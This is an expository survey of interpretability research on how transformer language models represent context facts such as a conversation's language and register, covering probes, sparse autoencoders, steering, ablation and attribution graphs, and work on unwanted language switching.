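# How language models internally track the language, speaker, format and setting of a conversation

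## What it means for a model to track a fact about its context

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text and adding it. Each prediction depends partly on the subject under discussion and partly on facts that may go unstated, such as which language is in use, who is speaking, how formal the tone is, and how the text is laid out. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of these models, try to find out where and how a model tracks these facts.

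Suppose a woman writes to an assistant in French and asks for a formal letter giving notice to her landlord. She specifies the layout: her address, the date, a line beginning "Objet :", then the salutation. After the "Objet" line, the model writes "Madame, Monsieur," or something close to it. That choice depends on the language, on the formal register, which rules out "Salut", and on the layout, which puts the salutation before the first paragraph. It also depends on the task, which is to draft a letter rather than explain one, and on the speaker, since the assistant is writing in the user's name. Hardly any of it follows from the subject of leases. Another fact about the context is whether a real tenant is asking or somebody is testing the model, which should make no difference to the letter.

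A context fact is a fact about the conversation rather than its subject matter, and a context representation is the pattern in the model's internal activity that carries that fact. A correct salutation is weak evidence of a context representation. The lines just above it are in French and look like the top of a letter, so a model might continue correctly from them without any lasting record of the request.

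### Tokens, layers and attention

The models discussed here are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, each vector has 2,304 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and its numbers at any stage are among the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token.

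With x for the residual stream at one position, DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write what a layer does in two steps, roughly as follows:

x′ = x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)

next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. For every token, attention computes a key, which indicates the kind of information available there (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025), and a value, which is the information itself. It also computes a query for the current token, compares it with the keys, and adds a blend of the values to that token's residual stream, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. The model caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares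 the residual stream to a highway running up through the layers, and attention to one running along the text.

A new token starts from a vector that depends on that token alone, so any information about the conversation must reach its position through attention. A transformer has no separate memory that holds a fact such as "this letter is formal" from one token to the next. But attention reads vectors that lower layers have already enriched with context, so information can pass through intermediate tokens. For example, a comma's vector can receive information from the clause before it, and a later word can then get that information from the comma.

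### Carrying, storage and recomputation

The model might carry the fact by writing it into the activations at every token, with each new position copying it from its neighbours. In a formal letter, "formal" would then be present even at commas and articles. Alternatively, the model might store the fact at a few earlier positions, such as the words of the request or the full stop after them, and use attention to retrieve it when a later token requires it. Or the model might recompute the fact from nearby text each time, without keeping it. Recomputing would work well enough for French, since almost any few French words are enough to identify the language.

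All three can produce the same letter, but three experiments distinguish them. One requires a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a fact from a model's activations.

| | Probe on neutral tokens, far from any cue | Cut late tokens' attention to the cue and to places that might store it | Run the model afresh on the nearby text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Finds the fact | Little changes | The fact disappears |
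| Storage | Finds nothing until a token needs the fact | Behaviour fails | The fact disappears |
| Recomputation | Finds nothing | Little changes | The fact is still there |

DeLise and Cromelin ran the comparison in the last column. They gave five openly available models a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code, and let each model keep only the newest 512 positions in its cache. In one condition the model kept the keys and values it had computed while the code was still in view. In the other it processed the last 512 tokens from scratch. As soon as the code left the window, processing from scratch gave an average accuracy of 24.4%, about the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidate answers. With the old keys and values kept, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B still chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97% and Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, while two small Qwen2.5 models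 managed 47% and 32%. The states of later tokens must therefore have held some information about the code, which rules out recomputation. Because the experiment measured only behaviour, it doesn't show whether many of those tokens held the information or only a few.

Blocking attention between particular tokens can show more precisely where a model keeps a fact. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that contain a person's name and then ask for it. When they blocked only the final position's attention to the name, the model almost always gave a wrong name or none, so the words in between had mostly not kept a copy. A fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" sometimes held enough information to recover the name, while "a human" hardly helped. When they instead stopped the words in between from attending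 to the name, the model often gave another form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell", and on two of the five prompt types it frequently failed to give the name in any form. A failure after blocking attention therefore doesn't prove that the tokens on the blocked path stored the fact, because they may have guided attention towards it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, observed a model looking up a fact from its context as it answered. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct then answers what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers ran two versions of a story and copied the activations at the final token from one run into the other (activation patching). Copying at layers 34 to 52 made the model name a drink that was wrong for both versions. The copied vector evidently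 held a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model used to look up a drink in the story it was reading. Copying transferred the drink itself only after layer 56. A probe for the drink at the final token would therefore probably have failed at layers 34 to 52, even though the model was about to name it.

A model can store a fact at tokens other than the words that expressed it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that older and much smaller models stored sentiment at commas and full stops. In stories where John loves parties and Mark hates them, they swapped activations in Pythia-2.8b and measured how far its preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell. Swapping only the activations at the commas reduced this preference by 37%, about the same as the 38% from swapping those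 at the words before them with the commas intact. Swapping both reduced it by 75%. With no filler after the key sentence, its full stop had 0.29 times the influence of its words. This rose to 1.15 times with 22 tokens of filler.

Two later papers also suggest this. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), swapping the first sentence's full stop has the most effect at about the layer where swapping the whole sentence stops having much effect, in both GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), deleting punctuation and common function words lowers performance even when GPT-4o selects only those it rates as safe to remove. This is weaker evidence because deletion also makes the text odd.

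Models seem to store coarse qualities, such as "positive", at commas more easily than exact names. The studies differ in model and task, so this contrast is tentative. But register and language look more like coarse qualities, so punctuation is a sensible place to look for them.

### Separating slow information from fast

Researchers must choose which fact to look for before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, often about 16,000. Each feature is a direction that ideally responds to a recognisable property of text. Ordinary sparse autoencoders process each token separately and tend to find features for things like the word "The" at the start of a sentence, which don't help researchers looking for facts that hold over a whole text, such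 as a letter.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained a fifth of the features to stay similar on adjacent tokens of one text and to differ between texts. On Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b, the resulting features were better than ordinary ones for identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech. They also reconstructed the activations about as well. When the researchers spliced four unrelated passages together, most of the strong features switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing into unrelated text. Carrying would produce this continued firing, since the nearby words no longer support the signal, but the evidence is one plotted example.

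*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) splits each activation of Gemma-2-2B into a part that the preceding context predicts and a part that is new. The predictable part made up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstructed vector by size. Its similarity to the slowly changing half of the model's activity was 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. Standard sparse autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 against that half and 0.54 against the quickly changing half. A search with a standard sparse autoencoder may therefore find no feature for register even if the model tracks it.

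Both methods train features to divide into slow and fast, so they were bound to find some version of that division. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead let each feature learn its own pace. Each feature has a running state equal to λ times its previous state plus (1 − λ) times its activation at the current token. The state follows the current token when λ is near 0 and averages over many tokens when λ is near 1. Training rewarded only good reconstruction, but most features still came out fast and a small share came out slow. A probe restricted to the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one restricted to features the researchers chose using subject labels.

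The same researchers measured how long a signal lasts after the token that triggers it. They measured the rise along a feature's direction when the feature fires, then computed how much of that rise remained some number of tokens later. The share fell more slowly in real documents than in a control text made of sentences from different documents. This does not show whether the model carries the signal forward or recomputes it, because the next sentence of a real document is usually about the same thing and can trigger the same signal again.

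A model can also track a fact without the corresponding features firing steadily throughout the context. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) starts from the observation that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions, and Anthropic's researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describe the emotion representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mainly local. One would expect scattered firing if the model stores a fact and fetches it.

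### Four tests

A model tracks a fact about its context if four conditions hold. The fact must be readable from the model's activations when content is held constant. It must stay readable over tokens that do not reveal it. It must also be separable from the subject matter, and the model must use it.

Researchers test readability with probes. To look for formality, a researcher might collect activations on formal and casual versions of the same letter, then either fit a classifier or subtract the average casual activation from the average formal one. The choice of method often makes little difference. Tigges and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction in five ways and got closely related directions. It is more important to hold the content constant. If all the formal letters concern leases and all the casual ones concern parties, the probe may be detecting the topic, which is then a confound,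 a property that varies together with the fact under study. Some confounds are harder to spot, such as a difference in format between test questions and real requests. Even a probe free of confounds shows only that a classifier can find the information in the activations, not that any later layer uses it.

To test whether the fact lasts, researchers apply the probe to neutral tokens well after the cue. The cuts and fresh runs in the table above help show how the fact got there. A failed probe is weak evidence that the fact is absent, because the fact may sit at another position or, as with the drinks, the model may hold a pointer to it.

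A researcher can check whether formality is separable from topic by training the probe on letters about leases and testing it on letters about dentists. A sparse autoencoder can provide further evidence if one of its features responds to formality whatever the topic. The researcher can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, and observing whether its behaviour changes. Adding the casual direction should change the tone of the letter without changing the landlord or the date. Tests on a finite set of topics can't show that a direction is separable from every topic.

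Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, most commonly steering. Tigges and colleagues subtracted larger and larger multiples of the sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing film review, and the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. The researchers were still wary of steering because it can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Successful steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without intervention.

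Ablation can help show whether a model relies on a representation, because it removes the representation and measures the effect. On film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had originally classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%, which suggests that the drop wasn't just a general effect of removing any direction. When an ablation has no effect, it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the representation, because other parts of a model sometimes make up for a missing one.

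An attribution graph shows which learned features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. DeLise and Cromelin suggest using Anthropic's version of the method, circuit tracing, to follow their secret code from token to token. Researchers can use such a graph to find a candidate path that neither probes nor steering would reveal, but they still need an intervention to confirm it. The graph also covers only that one prompt and omits anything the learned features don't capture.

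### How high is a high score?

How strongly a probe's accuracy, even 95%, supports the claim that a model tracks a fact depends on how much of the answer can be read directly from the words in the text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several well-known probing studies with static word vectors in place of a language model. A static vector records which other words a word tends to appear with and is the same in every sentence. Each story was represented by the average of its words' vectors. These averages were enough to distinguish twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models did better on several of the tasks, but a probe that succeeds on such stories may still be detecting vocabulary.

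Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this worry into a measurement. The floor is what a deliberately simple description of the input already predicts. When that description comes from the words alone, without the model's activations, it is a text-only floor; counts of short word or letter sequences are a typical choice. The ceiling is the best that anyone could predict from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and scores a probe by the share of it that the probe recovers:

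U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe for formality scores 0.95, a classifier that sees only the words scores 0.93 (the floor), and the ceiling is 1.00. Then U is 0.02 divided by 0.07, or about 0.29. With a floor of 0.50, the same probe would have a U of 0.90. U is also sensitive to small errors when the headroom between floor and ceiling is small. Raising the floor from 0.93 to 0.94, a change well within the error of most experiments, lowers U from 0.29 to 0.17. In such cases Garg compares the probe with the floor directly, which seems wise.

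The method supports some published results and weakens others. Probes on Llama-2 recover 63% to 77% of the headroom for the coordinates of places around the world, which is good evidence of separability. For places within New York City, the probes score 0.22 and 0.36, depending on the size of the model, against a floor of 0.33, so borough names and street numbers in the text could account for their entire performance. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reach 0.97 where the floor is at chance, which is also good evidence of separability. Garg's re-examination of probes for a user's age, gender and schooling was less favorable to the probes.

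A probe that scores at or below the floor does not show that the model lacks the representation. If the words of a text reveal the fact, the experiment cannot show whether the model represents it, and the only remedy is to use texts that do not reveal it. The score also does not measure whether the model uses the representation, as Garg says explicitly. If the text-only baseline used to set the floor is too crude, the floor will be too low and the probe will look better than it should.

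The ceiling matters most when testing whether a representation lasts. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the studies really disagree, and then gave them noisier data. The probe score for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U went from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, and the model was recovering as large a share of the remaining information as before. A probe score could fall over a long conversation for the same reason, without the representation getting worse.

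When no single floor is the right one, Garg recommends reporting several, each built from more of the input than the last. Two are especially useful for context facts: one built from the last few dozen words before the probed token, and one built from the whole conversation. If a probe for formality beats the first floor but only matches the second, the activations probably hold information from before those nearby words. That counts against recomputation, even though a simple predictor could also get the information from the whole conversation.

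## Which language the conversation is in

Language was one of the first facts about a conversation's context that researchers located inside language models. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues, and separately Quirke and colleagues, described single neurons in small models that fire throughout French or German text. Later studies of larger models found instead that each language has a few strong features or hundreds of neurons, mostly in the later layers, while features in the middle layers respond to the same meaning in many languages.

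Language is probably the easiest context fact to read from a model's activations. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) gave two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the same sentences in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. They then computed the direction along which the last layer's activations vary most (the first principal component). A classifier using only the position along this direction told pairs of languages apart with 96% to 100% accuracy, and was least accurate at telling English from Spanish.

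The words in the sentences can explain the result, though their topics can't, because the sentences were translations of each other. A small program called fastText identifies languages from text accurately enough that most of the studies below use it to judge what a model has written. The text-only floor, meaning the accuracy possible without looking inside the model, is therefore close to 1, and a probe can barely exceed it. The probe's high accuracy still shows that these models separate languages along a simple direction, which is useful for steering.

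### How researchers find language-specific units

One common way to find language-specific neurons is an entropy score. The researcher runs text in several languages through a model and records, for each neuron, the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active. Dividing each share by the sum of the shares gives proportions p that add up to 1. The score, language activation probability entropy, has one term per language:

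H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of German, Arabic and Chinese. Dividing each share by their 43% total gives proportions of 0.930 for French and 0.023 for each of the others. French contributes 0.07 to the entropy and the other languages about 0.09 each, for a total of 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). This low value indicates a specialised neuron, since a neuron equally active in all four languages would have the maximum entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

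Because the formula uses only proportions, a neuron active on 0.4% of French tokens and 0.01% of other tokens would also score 0.33, even though it would be inactive for almost all of a French text. Researchers therefore add thresholds for overall activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues applied the score to sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept a feature only if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, and if its rate in every other language was below half its highest rate. Of about two million features, 540 passed for 15 languages, and most of these features were in the middle to late layers. By counting which language's features fired most often in a new text, the researchers could identify its language about as well as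 fastText did.

Some of these features may track more than language. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each one. Its description of one English feature mentions filler words, hesitations and other marks of conversation, and its description of another mentions numbers, dates and punctuation in formal or factual writing. A score that compares only languages can't distinguish a feature for English from a feature for conversational English.

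Script is another confound, because a neuron that responds to Tibetan letters would count as a Tibetan neuron even if it carried no information beyond the current token. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used the entropy score to find neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the most specialised 1%, Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681. These three languages had more neurons than the languages in Latin script and shared few with them. Swedish and Danish shared 290, about three quarters of each language's total.

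Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, moved from neurons to features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Their monolinguality score measures how strongly a feature fires instead of how often:

ν = (mean activation on language L) − (average of its mean activations on the other languages)

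They computed this score on 100 sentences in each of ten languages, again translations of each other, for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest. However, the score depends on a feature's scale. A feature that averages 12 on Chinese and 1 elsewhere scores 11, while one that averages 40 on Chinese and 28 elsewhere scores 12, although it separates Chinese much less cleanly.

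Both scores require text in several languages, but Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found a way to use only one. They observed that many features active throughout Polish text, for example, respond to punctuation or white space, and reasoned that random strings of tokens should activate these too. So they ran 100 Polish sentences and 100 random strings through the model, kept the features active in every sentence, and discarded those also active in every random string. This removed nearly all of them, usually leaving fewer than five per language at the layer they examined. That is compatible with the 540 features found by Andrylie and colleagues, an average of about two per language and layer. Without the filter, the resulting steering vectors produced the right language about 18 times less often.

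### Does a feature follow the token or its surroundings?

All of these methods could still pick out features that fire on, for example, French words but carry no information about the conversation. Deng and colleagues tested this with sentences that change language at the last word. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and replaced that noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how strongly the language features fired on the noun, with and without the words before it.

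The Spanish feature was weak at every layer when a French or Korean noun appeared alone. When Spanish text came before the noun, the Spanish feature was stronger, though still weaker than on a Spanish noun, and the feature for the noun's own language was weaker. Both changes were larger in the deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. These features therefore depend on both the noun itself and the language of the text before it.

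The cue in this test comes immediately before the noun, so the result doesn't show how long the information lasts. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a small number of features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. The tokens where they are inactive are mostly at the start of a text, where French, English and German are hard to tell apart. This steady activity doesn't show that the model carries the language forward from earlier tokens, because recomputing it at each token of a French text would give the same pattern.

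A conversation that changes language is a better test. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 multi-turn conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and had the user change language partway through. When the user changed from English to another language, the five models tested replied in the new language 89% to 99% of the time. When the user changed to English, GPT-5 replied in English more than 95% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise stayed in the conversation's earlier language. These two models can't have recomputed the language from the latest message alone, since that message was in English. But they could still attend to the earlier turns, so the experiment doesn't distinguish carrying from storage.

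The divergence between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shows that the language a model is reading can differ from the language in which it will reply, though the two never differ in ordinary text. Researchers who look for features in translated sentences find those that track the language being read. Steering these features would test whether they also determine the language of the reply.

### Steering a model into another language

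Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the language of Gemma-2-9B's output by altering one feature at one layer. To choose the feature, they took 1,000 English sentences with translations into each of four languages, and subtracted each feature's activation on the English from its activation on the translations. Measuring this difference at the final token of each sentence worked better than averaging over all tokens. They kept the three features with the largest differences at each layer. They then gave the model 500 English openings, raised one of these features by its measured difference, and let the model write up to 50 tokens. For comparison, they asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to write in the target language.

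| Target language | In target language, steered | In target language, asked | Similarity to prompt, steered | Similarity to prompt, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

The similarity scores come from LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of texts across languages and gives 1 to identical meanings. Chou and colleagues conclude that steering largely preserves meaning, partly on the grounds that two English continuations of the same prompt have a similarity of only 0.456. But the steered scores compare a continuation with its prompt, not with another continuation. The researchers also gave a similarity of zero to any output in the wrong language, which lowers the instructed model's scores most. Dividing each similarity by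 its success rate removes the effect of the zeros and gives about 0.46 to 0.52 for steered text and 0.74 to 0.78 for the instructed model's text. Steering therefore seems to lose more meaning than the scores in the table would lead a reader to think, although an instructed model may simply repeat more of its prompt.

The researchers collected no human ratings of fluency. In their examples, the new language usually begins mid-sentence and reads fairly well, with some errors. One French continuation follows "A just society should provide" with "for la justice sociale doit assurer", which isn't grammatical in either language, and a Spanish one calls learning opportunities "accesibles y accesibles" ("accessible and accessible"). The content also changes. Without steering, the model wrote that artificial intelligence is important because it can help solve problems, but when steered towards Spanish,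 it wrote that artificial intelligence is the intelligence humans have and no other animal can have.

For Spanish and French, steering worked best at layers 29 to 36 of the model's 42 and had very little effect in early layers. Chou and colleagues also measured which parts of the model contribute to the language features. At layers 23 and 29, where steering suddenly improves, most of the contribution comes from attention in the same layer, and at layer 29 one attention head dominates for all four languages. In the next few layers, the features come mostly from layer 29's output. This is consistent with attention copying information about the language from earlier tokens at a few depths and the residual stream then carrying it forward, but the analysis is correlational.

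Other studies add a whole vector, typically the average activation in the target language minus the average in the source language. Adding it at every token also makes the model worse at text in other languages. Deng and colleagues therefore added the vector only at tokens where one of the source language's two strongest features was active. Across three models and nine languages, the models continued a text in the intended language 72% to 97% of the time, compared with 76% to 95% when the vector was added at every token in a single layer. The restriction usually reduced the damage to other languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate for French from 86.8% to 96.1% but lowered the rate for Thai from 88.4% to 78.0%.

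Wong and colleagues compared their own features with this gated method and several others on a harder task. The prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one, so the steering had to determine the language. They multiplied the success rate by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The English source fixes the content, so the product falls when steering damages meaning or fluency. Averaged over three models, twelve languages and three datasets, their method scored 21.8, the plain difference vector 20.5 and the gated method 14.1. Naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. The gated method was competitive on Llama but weak on both Gemma 3 models, so its advantage may depend on the model or the task.

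The ranking changed when the models had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language. On F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, steering with the LangFIR features scored 19.4 and steering with the plain difference vector scored 18.9. A written request for the target language scored 10.8, below the 13.2 for models given no request or steering. Models given the request still answered almost entirely in English. Wong and colleagues suspect that a long English passage biases the models towards English too strongly for a short instruction to overcome. If so, the surrounding language affects the reply much as it affected the features on foreign nouns.

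Models also rely on these features when nobody steers them. When Deng and colleagues removed a language's two strongest features from the residual stream at one layer, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language but only slightly worse in others. At some layers, removing both French features hurt French more than the combined effect of removing each one alone, which suggests that either feature can partly make up for the loss of the other. Related languages can share features. At six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing the French features at those layers also made the model worse at predicting Spanish.

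Wong and colleagues got similar results on Llama-3.1-8B for every language they report except English. At most layers, removing the English features changed almost nothing, and even the strongest one was barely active on English text. They suggest that the model mixes English with its general concepts, so no small set of features isolates English.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small"

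Steering shows that a model has a control for language, but not how that control connects to the rest of the computation. Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace that connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the same short prompt in three languages. The English version was `The opposite of "small" is "`, ending with an open quotation mark. The graphs consist of features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

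The computation runs in nearly the same way in each language:

1. At the word "small", "petit" or "小", early features respond to the idea of small size. In French, other features first reassemble "contraire" (opposite), which the tokenizer has cut into pieces.
2. At the final quotation mark, features in the middle layers become active that respond just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective.
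3. These antonym features seem to change what attention retrieves from the earlier words. As a result, features that promote words for "large" become active, and they do so in many languages.
4. Meanwhile, features in the first few layers at the same quotation mark respond to the language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, for example, and others to the beginning of a French document.
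5. The language features and the "large" features together activate a feature for the word in the right language, and the model writes "large", "grand" or "大".

The quotation mark by itself indicates little about the language, so attention must have brought that information from the preceding words. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The third step is partly conjecture, because the method can't show how features change attention.

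To test the graph, the researchers replaced one part of it at a time. First they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The change appeared only at about four times the features' natural strength, and the researchers used six times. Next they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from English, and the model wrote the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Finally they replaced the early language features with those of another language, and the model wrote the word for "large" in that language. In each case the other two parts of the computation continued to work. This is the clearest evidence in this field that a model can separate language from content, though it comes from prompts with one-word answers.

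A broader comparison supports the idea of shared features. The researchers recorded which features fired on paragraphs about many subjects and on their French and Chinese translations. A paragraph and its translation shared few features in the first and last layers. They shared many more in the middle layers, and more than unrelated paragraphs did. Translations had more features in common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different scripts.

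Harrasse and colleagues studied where this structure comes from by training their own models. Four of them had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up between 20% and 90% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese made up the rest. In all four, features were fairly language-specific in the early layers, mixed in the middle and more specific again towards the end. A fifth model, trained without English, showed the same pattern, so models of this kind don't need English, or any dominant language, as a bridge between the others. Smaller models with four layers didn't show the pattern, so it may require more layers.

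The two studies differ on which features set the output language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers changed the language by replacing features in the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues found such early features only sometimes, and in their graphs the features that determine the language are in late layers. When they switched off the late features of one language and added those of another, the correct word in the new language became much more likely. But to make it the model's top prediction, they usually had to alter other features too or try a range of strengths.

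One possible reason is the timing of the swap. After an early change, every later layer can adapt to the new language, while a late change has to override work the model has already done for the old one. But early steering did little in Gemma-2-9B, which counts against this explanation. However, Chou and colleagues changed only one feature, while in Claude 3.5 Haiku the researchers replaced a whole group, and the models also differ greatly in size.

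Harrasse and colleagues also found that sharing was limited when the next word was a determiner such as "a" or "the", with most of the circuit staying specific to the language. This makes sense, because the choice between the French "le" and "la" depends on the noun's gender, and English has no equivalent.

English differs from other languages in several of these studies. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual "large" features promote the English word more directly than words in other languages, and the English quotation-mark features work largely by suppressing other features that would suppress the English word. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages have fewer features that fire on most of their tokens, and Wong and colleagues found that removing the English features had almost no effect. English seems to be what these models write when nothing pushes them towards another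 language, so a probe for English may be detecting the absence of other languages.

### When a model slips into the wrong language

Models sometimes switch languages without being asked or steered to, for instance by putting a Chinese word in the middle of a Thai answer. These slips test whether language is separate from meaning outside the short prompts used in the attribution graphs. If the two are separate, a model should be able to slip into the wrong language while keeping the meaning intact, and correcting the language should not change the content.

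*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families and found unwanted Chinese across the families, most often in Thai and Arabic answers. Using the wrong language is still rare overall, according to *Language Confusion Gate* (2026), and when it happens, words in the correct language are usually among the model's most likely candidates. This is consistent with an error only in the choice of language, not in the choice of what to express.

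The failure seems to happen late in the computation. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025) examined the positions where the language changes, which they call confusion points. They translated the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word and traced the switches to failures in the final layers. These layers contain most of the language-specific units and convert a shared representation into a word in a particular language.

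*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes the slips to the interaction of two processes. In this account, small groups of neurons maintain the target language, while another process represents the meaning of the response across languages. The model tends to switch languages when the second process becomes too strong and weakens the first.

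*SASFT* found that when a model mistakenly switches to Chinese, for example, its Chinese features have unusually high pre-activations, which are their values before the autoencoder sets weak ones to zero. This could happen because control of the target language weakens, which lets another language's features become strong enough to determine the output. Gurgurov and colleagues saw something similar when they switched off the neurons of one major language after another while a model answered English questions. Each time, the model moved to the next most probable language. But high Chinese pre-activations could also come first and cause the loss of control, and measurements taken at the moment of the switch can't show which came first.

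Repairs offer a more direct test, since each one acts on a suspected cause. Goncharov and colleagues used their principal component to keep a model in English after it had read a text that changes from English to another language in mid-sentence. At each new token they measured the position p of the activation along the language direction v, relative to the average over all their calibration text, and then changed the activation h:

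h′ = h + s·p·v

Since v has length 1, the new position is (1 + s)p, so setting s to −1 would erase the language component. The values that worked best were between −2.2 and −5, and −5 moves the activation to the opposite side of the average, four times as far out as before. So this repair pushes the activation hard towards English instead of only removing a stray signal.

The method reduced language mixing on Llama-3.2-1B. The code-switching index, which measures how much a text mixes languages, fell from 0.64 to 0.03 for English and Chinese and from 0.62 to 0.11 for English and Spanish. Text continued from purely English input scored 0.02. But small changes in s could turn fluent mixed text into endless repetition, which the index can't detect because repeating one English phrase gives a perfect score. For Hindi in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best value of s was positive, which would strengthen the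 other language if v were a language direction. Goncharov and colleagues infer that the largest variation in that case is something other than language.

Fine-tuning the model seems to do less harm than intervening at every token. *SASFT* uses the language features to guide fine-tuning. In experiments on five models and three languages, it reduced unexpected language switching by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and in one case eliminated it. Scores on six multilingual benchmarks stayed level or improved. If the language features also carried much of the meaning, one would expect those scores to fall, so this is decent evidence that language and meaning are separable, although benchmarks would miss subtle changes in what a model writes. The ICML paper also reports less switching after fine-tuning only a very small set of language-related neurons.

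*Language Confusion Gate* adds a small component to an unchanged model. The component predicts which families of languages are appropriate at each point and blocks words from the others only when necessary, so the model can still deliberately quote another language. This works because the model's top candidates normally include a suitable word. Since the method acts only on the output, it is weaker evidence about the model's internal representation than the other repairs are.

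The choice of features affects how well an intervention works. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (2026) compares selecting transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B by how strongly they fire, by how often they fire, and by descriptions that a language model wrote for them. All three sets could control the language across seven languages, and the features chosen by frequency did best overall. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that features that fire on most of a language's tokens determined the output.

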